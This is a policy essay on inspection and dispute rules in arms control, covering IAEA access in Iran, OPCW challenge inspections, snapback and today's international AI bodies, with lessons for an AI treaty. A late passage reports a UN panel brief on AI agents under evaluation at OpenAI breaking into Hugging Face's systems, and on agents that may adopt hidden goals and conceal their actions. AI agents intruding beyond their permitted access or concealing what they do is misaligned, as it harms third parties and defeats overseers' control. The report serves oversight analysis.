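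In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several IAEA inspectors at once, having recently barred another. *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) reports that the two steps removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said these inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He called the withdrawal "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Two months later he called it a "very serious blow" to the Agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

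Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). This is an odd reason to bar inspectors, because the stated complaint was not about anything they had done and the four governments are not allowed to instruct the IAEA.

A state that refuses experienced inspectors could weaken inspections even if the number of inspectors stays the same. An experienced inspector can notice that the machines in an enrichment plant are connected in a way the state has not declared, as the IAEA did at Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023. A less experienced one might weigh the uranium correctly but miss the undeclared connections.

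The Board called on Iran in June 2024 to reverse the decision but never forced it to do so. That November, Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors.

### The report, the resolution and the bombing

On 31 May 2025 Grossi gave the Board an assessment of a different problem, dating from 2019. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had not explained them to the Agency's satisfaction. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

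That same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, before the inspectors could go. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Iran cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

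The two sides made some progress. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared sites. In October and November inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities. But Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement itself, according to a November report by the Agency described in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. UN sanctions had meanwhile returned. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day, 72 days after signing it.

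Inspections of undamaged sites continued nonetheless. By 27 February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into all of them at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the Agency stopped work for the second time. Its inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days in June, then visited no sites until the autumn.

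On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Once the Board had found non-compliance, the Statute required it to report Iran, but it put this off at five meetings over 15 months. The Western governments that proposed the resolution presented the delay as patience in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), published by the UK government.

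By November, inspectors had still never seen the Isfahan plant, and the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the Agency had urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in. Bushehr remained the only place they had recently visited. Russia built that plant and supplies its fuel, which may help explain why Iran kept it open to them.

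### Iran's case and the replies

Iran makes several arguments, and they are not equally strong.

An inspected state may object that the Agency serves its enemies. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused the United States and the three European governments of "instrumentalizing the agency" and exploiting their numbers on the Board. Western governments did draft the resolutions. Four of them proposed the September 2026 resolution and 13 others sponsored it, but at least six governments outside that group also voted for it. A vote by governments is poor evidence of whether inspectors are biased, and the uranium traces came from physical samples. However, Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

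Iran also complains of leaks. The model agreement forbids the Agency from publishing what it learns or passing it to any state, though it may give the Board the information the Board needs. Confidential reports on Iran still reach journalists regularly. Reuters had seen the November 2026 report days before the Board discussed it. Any government that receives these reports could be the source, so barring inspectors would do little to stop the leaks.

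A third charge is that the Agency's findings gave Israel an excuse for war. In June 2025 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, told Grossi that Western governments had used his "biased" report to write the resolution, and that Israel had then used the resolution as a pretext. This has some force because the bombing began the morning after the vote. But a campaign like that must have been planned well before the vote, and Israel would probably have attacked without the resolution. Grossi also said within days that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and Baghaei replied that this came too late. An inspectorate should not withhold a true finding because a government might misuse it, but it can say what the finding does not prove.

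Iran's strongest argument concerns inspection under attack. In February 2026 it told the Agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued, and inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

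Grossi answered that Iran could not make cooperation depend on the removal of "perceived threats". On the first day of the attacks, he had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and had recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter, but he did not give the condemnation Iran wanted. The Western governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but Farrey (2026) replied on their behalf, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, that no "current technical or nuclear safety reason" keeps inspectors out. This reply addresses radiation and rubble but not Iran's fear of another raid. One of the four governments had also bombed the sites. Britain, France and Germany said in March that they had not taken part (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

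Danger to inspectors cannot explain everything Iran has withheld. The Agency asked for a written report on the uranium at the bombed sites, and offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. Neither would require anyone to enter a bombed site. Iran has provided neither the report nor the design information, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

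A paper report could be dangerous in another way, though. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The United States sits on the Board, so Iran would have been telling a government that had just bombed it where to find the rest of its uranium. The Agency could have limited the locations to the few staff who needed them, as the model agreement allows, but the Board had asked for them too. A government hiding uranium would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell whether Iran's motive is protection or concealment.

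An AI inspectorate would face this problem from the start, because a register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. The draft superintelligence treaty discussed earlier would give both Washington and Beijing everything the inspectors learn, and would permit strikes on AI hardware.

### What the rule caused and what the war caused

Inspectors lost access in Iran in stages, and only one of them involved designation.

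| Date | What inspectors lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Visits to undeclared sites and centrifuge workshops, and early notice of new plants | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and other commitments |
| September 2023 | About a third of the most experienced inspectors | Iran withdrew their designations |
| June 2025 | All access | The Agency stopped work under attack and withdrew its staff |
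| July 2025 to February 2026 | The bombed sites, and information about their uranium | Iran refused, citing the attacks |
| 28 February 2026 | All access | The Agency stopped work under attack |
| From June 2026 | Everything except Bushehr | Iran refused, citing continuing threats |

The Agency kept measuring Iran's uranium after Iran barred some of its inspectors in 2023. When the bombing started, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Iran had held only about 122 kg in August 2023, so the remaining inspectors must have checked most of the stock after their colleagues left. It is unknown what the barred specialists might have noticed besides the weight. The dispute over undeclared sites was already four years old when Iran barred the inspectors, so the barring did not cause it.

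After the first war, Iran let the same inspectorate visit the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, which also suggests that it was not objecting to particular people. In its reports of February and June 2026, the Agency did not blame its failure to verify the stock on a shortage of accepted inspectors.

Even without a right to refuse individual inspectors, Iran could still have shut them all out in July 2025. A stricter designation rule would have kept better inspectors in the country from 2023 until June 2025, but it would not have brought them back after the bombing. The right to refuse may even have helped before the war, because it let Iran protest without expelling everyone.

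### Better rules for refusing people

The simplest remedy is a larger pool of inspectors, but it works only if enough of them have the right skills. Suppose a country has accepted 120 inspectors, of whom 12 can tell from the pipework what an enrichment plant is doing. If it bars four of the 12, the Agency loses about 3 per cent of its inspectors for that country but a third of those with the skill it most needs. Hiring another hundred generalists would not help. An AI body would have the same difficulty. Few people can judge from a cluster's records whether someone is training a forbidden model, and many of them have worked for companies in the two countries most likely to object to each other's nationals.

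Another remedy is to allow refusal only for cause, such as evidence of spying or a financial interest. This would have ruled out Iran's 2023 reprisal, assuming someone had the authority to reject its reasons. But a government may be right to suspect inspectors of spying, as Iraq partly was in the 1990s, and a government with a valid suspicion may be unable to prove it without exposing how it found out.

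In American jury selection, each side may dismiss a few jurors without explanation, and any number for a reason that the judge accepts. An inspection treaty could similarly let a state refuse one inspector in ten without explanation and require it to convince an independent panel before refusing more. The limit would have to apply within each speciality, so that if there were 12 enrichment experts, a state could bar only one of them without explanation. It would also have to count everyone currently barred, or a government could remove one expert each year until none remained.

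Replacing a refused inspector also needs a deadline. Under the model agreement a state has 30 days to consider each new name, so three refusals in a row can leave a post empty for three months, while the Agency aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon within one month. A treaty could keep an inspector in place until the state has accepted a substitute with the same skills, except when the state uses one of its free refusals. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against objecting to inspectors after notice of an inspection would stop a government from using even its free refusals at the last minute.

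These limits would matter little if a state could ignore them without consequence. A treaty could require the head of the inspectorate to announce, without a vote, that the inspectorate can no longer verify a state's declarations once the number of specialists the state accepts falls below a fixed minimum. Other governments would still have to decide how to respond, but the refusing state could not count on a long argument over whether there was a problem.

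Remote monitoring requires no visas and avoids suspicion of individual inspectors, and the model agreement already encourages the use of instruments. But it still needs the host's cooperation. After February 2021 Iran withheld recordings from some of the Agency's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras in response to a Board resolution. Satellites are harder to refuse, but in early 2026 they showed the Agency regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, without showing what the vehicles were carrying. Sensors on AI chips could report more than a photograph does, but their owner could disconnect them. A treaty would need to treat a lost signal as grounds for a prompt visit, so the state would still have to accept inspectors.

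None of these rules would make a state admit inspectors while it expected to be bombed. A treaty could settle in advance how soon after an attack on a monitored site the state must declare what survived, which few officials may learn where it is, and in what order inspectors return. Iran and the Agency had to negotiate such terms after the bombing, while one of the attackers sat on the Agency's Board.

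## What should happen when members cannot agree

The disputes over inspectors in Iran repeatedly went back to a board or council of governments that had to agree before it could act. A treaty can instead set in advance what happens if the members do not agree. This default rule often decides who holds power, because many governments prefer not to take sides.

Suppose a council of ten governments is considering an inspection of a suspected site. Four want it, three oppose it and three abstain to avoid offending anyone. The inspection does not happen if it needs six votes in favour, but it goes ahead if six votes are needed to stop it. The same votes therefore protect the suspect under the first rule and help the accuser under the second.

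### An inspection that takes 31 votes to stop

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects a breach may demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The accuser sends its request simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, the 41 governments that supervise the organisation. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, prepares a team, and passes the request to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

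Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving a request for a challenge inspection to block it. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to block. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them support it, abstain or miss the meeting. It also goes ahead if the Council has not reached a decision within the 12 hours.

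The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host country some protection during an inspection. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and it can negotiate how much they see. The convention's verification annex also allows it to cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. Inspectors can still look for nerve agent with the computers off, but an AI treaty that copied these rules would let the host log off the computers that hold the evidence.

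In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call strong inspection powers vital to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. But in nearly 30 years no government has used the power to request a challenge inspection.

### Why no government has asked for one

The Chemical Weapons Convention stops other governments from blocking a challenge inspection, but a government has good reasons not to request one. It must give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted call. The accused state then has several days to move drums of chemicals. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear a state it still believes guilty, and the Council will consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the cost. The accuser can also expect a demand to inspect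 one of its own laboratories.

Governments also have milder options, such as putting questions to another member, which must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used this right to ask Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Any of the 45 could then have demanded an inspection, and Russia had nowhere near the 31 Council votes needed to stop it, but none of them did. After so many years without a challenge inspection, governments would probably treat the first request as a serious break in relations, which makes it harder to be the first to ask.

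The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. But governments have less reason to fear an inspection each year, because their rivals have held back from requesting one since 1997.

Letting officials decide has not solved the problem. IAEA staff can request a "special inspection" when routine ones leave doubts, but the Agency has not used this power since North Korea refused such an inspection in 1993, according to *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023). Weeks after that request, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could reduce the need for accusations by inspecting a fixed number of sites chosen by lot each year, so that an inspection would not imply suspicion of the host. The lottery could include only listed sites,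 so inspecting secret ones would still require an accusation.

### Twenty-four days in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to sanctions. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), contained a timetable for disputes over sites that Iran had not declared. Its full text is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*.

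The IAEA first had to explain its suspicion to Iran and ask for clarification. Iran had no deadline for replying, but the Agency judged for itself whether the reply was good enough. If it wasn't, the Agency could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days from the request to agree on access or on some other way to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission of the eight participants had seven days to advise on what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to do it.

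The Commission normally decided by consensus, but under the JCPOA's *Annex IV* it could settle a dispute over access to a site with five of its eight votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could therefore open a site to inspectors over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. No quorum was required, so Iran could not have blocked a decision by boycotting the vote.

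The rule still required five votes after the United States withdrew in 2018, so the four remaining Western participants needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself. The negotiators had prepared for Iranian obstruction, but not for the departure of a government whose vote the rule depended on.

The deal exempted no type of site from inspection, though requests for access could not aim to interfere with military activities. Alterman, a critic of the deal, objected that it gave Iran prior notice and kept inspectors out of any site that Iran called military, but the second claim overstates the restriction. The delay of up to 24 days before access was a more serious weakness. Uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean away, but computer modelling of a warhead leaves almost none, and someone hiding an AI training run could delete the records in far less than 24 days.

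The Agency never used the 24-day procedure. When Iran refused it access to two old sites in January 2020, the Agency relied on its ordinary inspection rights and then on a Board resolution, and inspectors got in after about seven months. The 24-day procedure would have been much faster, but by then the Western participants no longer had five votes.

### Sanctions that returned unless the Council voted

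After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions in stages. New sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Western governments expected that if they lifted the sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto their return. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore included a procedure called snapback, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring the sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

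Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant that suspected a breach took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the Commission had five more to consider the board's opinion. If the complainant was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force when the 30 days ended. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

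The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It pointed out that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the argument. The Council's president took no action, and most governments ignored the US announcement that sanctions were back. A default rule can take effect without a vote, but governments still have to accept that someone validly triggered it, and the resolution did not say who would decide that.

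Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their right to do so expired. According to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Twelve days later Iran signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections. The Europeans thought this was not enough because the agreement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

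On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). Each proposal needed nine votes to pass, so both would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

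The deadline probably helped bring about the Cairo agreement, although Iran had other reasons to negotiate so soon after a war. Once the sanctions were back, the three governments had no similar threat left. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) had warned that Iran might then have no motive to work with the Agency. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November, after another Board resolution, but stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2015 resolution had recorded Iran's statement that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the nuclear deal. Snapback could punish a breach only by ending that deal, so it was useless against small breaches.

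### What Russia and China could still block

Russia's envoy told the Council in September 2025 that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to RFE/RL (2025). Russia and China deny that the three European states had the right to start the procedure. They argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

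Russia and China could not stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they could obstruct their monitoring. A committee of Security Council members oversees the sanctions, and in September 2026 it had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The UN Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of independent experts that was supposed to report violations, but their appointment needs consensus and the Council never approved them.

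In March 2026 the United States held the Council's rotating presidency and took over the chair's duties. It drafted a committee report, which also needed consensus, and Russia and China objected. The draft apparently recorded that the committee had not met in nearly six months. The committee had still dealt with nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, so some governments were treating the sanctions as binding.

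On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal, supported by 11 members, to extend the mandate of the experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States said the two countries wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. Russia called the proposal legally baseless.

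In March 2024, Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea by vetoing the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date. If a mandate expires unless members renew it, an opponent can veto the renewal, whereas if it continues until members end it, a supporter can veto its termination. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal ensured that a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning, but they left the appointment and renewal of the experts who monitor those sanctions open to one. Similarly, the WTO's founders protected rulings from a veto but not the appointment of judges.

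Western governments are now looking outside the UN. One possibility is to copy the team of willing governments that replaced the North Korea panel (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body for Iran (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Such a body could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have no duty to answer its questions.

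### Outvoting Russia at the OPCW

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides another way to resolve a deadlock. When all the members meet, they try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise, after which a decision can pass with two thirds of the votes cast.

This rule mattered most in a dispute over Syria. From 2015 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW had the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks there, and it blamed the Syrian government for several. The Security Council had to renew the team's mandate regularly, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal in November 2017. Britain and others then took the question to the OPCW, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers. The proposal needed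 71 votes and got 82.

Russia said that the members had exceeded the convention, and a Russian official compared the OPCW to the sinking Titanic. That November, Russia opposed the budget that paid for the new investigators, but the budget passed by 99 votes to 27. Russia did not leave, and in 2019 it joined a consensus to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed, to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

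The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept working even when its members disagreed. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several chemical attacks, including the one on Douma. In 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States, the last state with a declared chemical weapons stockpile, had destroyed it.

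Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in November 2023, when members elected other Eastern European candidates. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the region's five seats goes "as a rule" to the state with the most significant chemical industry, but this did not keep Russia on the council. At the IAEA, the corresponding seats are not filled by election.

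Russia could stay in the OPCW because the votes did it little harm. It had finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, the investigators were naming its ally, and the OPCW cannot punish anyone. As a member, it could still speak, vote in the full conference and see other states' declarations. But taking part does not guarantee compliance. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

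Majority voting protects an organisation from a great power only when that power has few allies. In 2002, the United States needed only 48 votes to remove José Bustani as Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

### The IAEA's unused arbitration clause

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets either the agency or the state demand arbitration of a dispute over what the agreement means or how it applies. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If either side has not named its arbitrator after 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not agreed on a chair after another 30, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so a state cannot prevent a tribunal from forming by refusing to take part. Decisions need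 two of the three votes and bind both sides.

The arbitration clause excludes the most important disputes. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, the state may not take that finding, or any action based on it, to arbitration. The Board can also demand urgent action while an arbitration is under way. According to Fisher and Mayhew, governments negotiated the exception because they did not want arbitrators to weaken the Board's power to judge compliance.

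The exception stops a state from blocking a finding by appealing, as governments now do at the WTO. But it also gives a board of governments the final say on whether a state is guilty. Although the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, the state cannot ask an independent body to decide whether the finding was fair.

Neither the Agency nor any state has ever used the arbitration clause. All six cases that the Board had reported to the Security Council by 2023 fell under the exception. Fisher and Mayhew think arbitration could still help with other disputes, such as prolonged obstruction of inspectors. Iran's decision in 2023 to withdraw the designations of the experienced inspectors might have qualified. So might its decision in 2021 to stop giving early notice of new plants, which the Agency says Iran could not do unilaterally.

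Both sides have reasons to avoid a tribunal. If the Agency lost, other states might copy the winner's behaviour. If the state lost, it would face a binding ruling, which is harder to dismiss than a vote by its rivals. Arbitration between states and international organisations is rare in any case. *PCA Response to Questionnaire* (2023) reports that the Permanent Court of Arbitration had administered 54 disputes involving international organisations by April 2023, and that states were the opposing party in only two.

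A new treaty could allow arbitrators to review the board's findings while keeping those findings in force until they rule. The accused state would get an independent hearing but could not use it to stall, and the board would have more reason to document its evidence carefully.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who must act to stop the process | Time allowed | Use made | Effect on participation |
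|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | 31 of the 41 Council members must vote against it | 12 hours | None | Untested |
| Access under the Iran deal | Four of the eight participants must withhold their votes (three of seven after the United States left) | 24 days from the request | None | Untested |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Nine Security Council members must vote to keep them lifted, with no veto | 30 days | Once, in 2025, after a failed American attempt in 2020 | Iran ended its inspection agreement but stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
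| OPCW majority vote | More than a third of those voting must vote against | 24 hours' delay | Several votes, including the one in 2018 | Russia stayed |
| IAEA arbitration | Neither party can stop it, but a Board finding is exempt | 30 days for each appointment | None | Untested |

No government has left a treaty because of any rule in the table. This is weak evidence for AI, because none of the rules has forced a great power to open one of its own sites, and the most important AI sites are in the United States and China. The sanctions targeted Iran, and the 2018 vote exposed Syria.

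A default rule is also easier to carry out when it does not depend on the loser's cooperation. Sanctions can return whether or not Iran agrees, but a host can keep inspectors out of a data centre even under a rule that they "shall have access" after 12 hours. An AI treaty could attach the default to something other governments control, for example by stopping deliveries of advanced chips until the inspectors got in. That would work only against a country that still needed to import the chips.

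## How today's international AI bodies choose people and handle disagreement

No international body can yet send inspectors into an AI company, so nobody has had to write default rules for such inspections. Existing bodies have easier jobs. Two groups of scientists summarise research, one for the United Nations and one with a secretariat in the British government, and a network of national institutes compares ways of testing models. Among international bodies, only the European Commission can give AI companies orders, and it must do so under European Union law. Governments have quarrelled over appointments and money even in bodies that have no power.

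### The UN's forty scientists

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when its members see a need. It covers only non-military AI and assesses existing research without recommending policies.

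The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General need only give those nominations "due consideration". Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures current, but the UN does not have to publish them. The resolution has no rule on removing a member, on second terms or on settling disagreements inside the panel.

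More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with two abstentions, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, which it had also joined in criticising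 the WTO secretariat. Because the Assembly could appoint members by vote, the United States could not keep the seats empty, as it has at the WTO's Appellate Body. Two of the nominees came from the United States anyway, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to one candidate, an expert nominated by Russia. It said he or she had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 candidates as a single list, so Ukraine could not withhold support from one without withholding it from all of them.

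### What a government can do about a finding it dislikes

The UN does not review or approve its AI panel's findings. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line. During the negotiations on the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest way to guide it, but richer countries refused. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

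*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 governments could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, but could change its wording only by a two-thirds majority. A government that lost the argument could have recorded its objection but not vetoed the text. With enough allies, it could also have rewritten the report's scientific findings, which is probably why the idea worried people who wanted the panel to be independent.

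Under the rules governments adopted, a government can question the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. It can also try to end or change the panel's mandate at a UN review due in late 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. The resolution provides that the Assembly "may" decide then whether the panel continues, but does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

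At the meeting that appointed the UN AI panel's scientists, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, presented a smooth consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell whether one member or nineteen objected to a conclusion. After the leaks over the chemical attack in Douma, an official way to record dissent looks like a simple safeguard, but the AI panel has not yet adopted one.

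The panel has already moved from summarising research to judging an event at a named company. On 21 September it published a brief on a breach that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel found that basic security practices had apparently been overlooked. It also raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the resolution gives a company no right to see a draft or to reply. A literature review can do without a right of reply, but an account of one company's accident is closer to an inspection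 report, where the inspected party would normally expect one.

### The Safety Report and the institutes

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers he recruits decide the text, and they serve for one edition at a time. Britain provides the secretariat. The report names its contributors and their institutions, so readers can check for conflicts of interest themselves. A government that dislikes a passage can argue with the writers or publish its own view, but it cannot block the passage.

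The network of national AI institutes has even less formal structure, with no treaty and no common staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its founders as ten countries and the EU's AI Office. The countries include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Each government hires and pays its own experts under its own rules, which also determine what the experts may own. Members have since dropped "safety" from several names. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the group is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

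An institute that disagrees with the others can publish its own results or stop attending meetings. The institutes do at least look for the causes of disagreement. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Llama model from Meta and reported that small differences in method could affect the scores. Two honest teams can therefore reach different answers about one model, and nobody in the network decides between them.

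### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its officials work under EU staff rules that forbid them to take instructions from any government. The office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models, test, restrict or recall the models, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

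A scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Act's rules for choosing this panel are stricter about industry than the UN's:

| | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Size and term | 40 people for three years | Up to 60 people for two years, renewable |
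| Nationality | At most two members each | Fair geographical spread |
| Employer | At most two from one employer, none from the UN | Independent of every AI provider |
| Declarations of interest | Given to the UN | Published |
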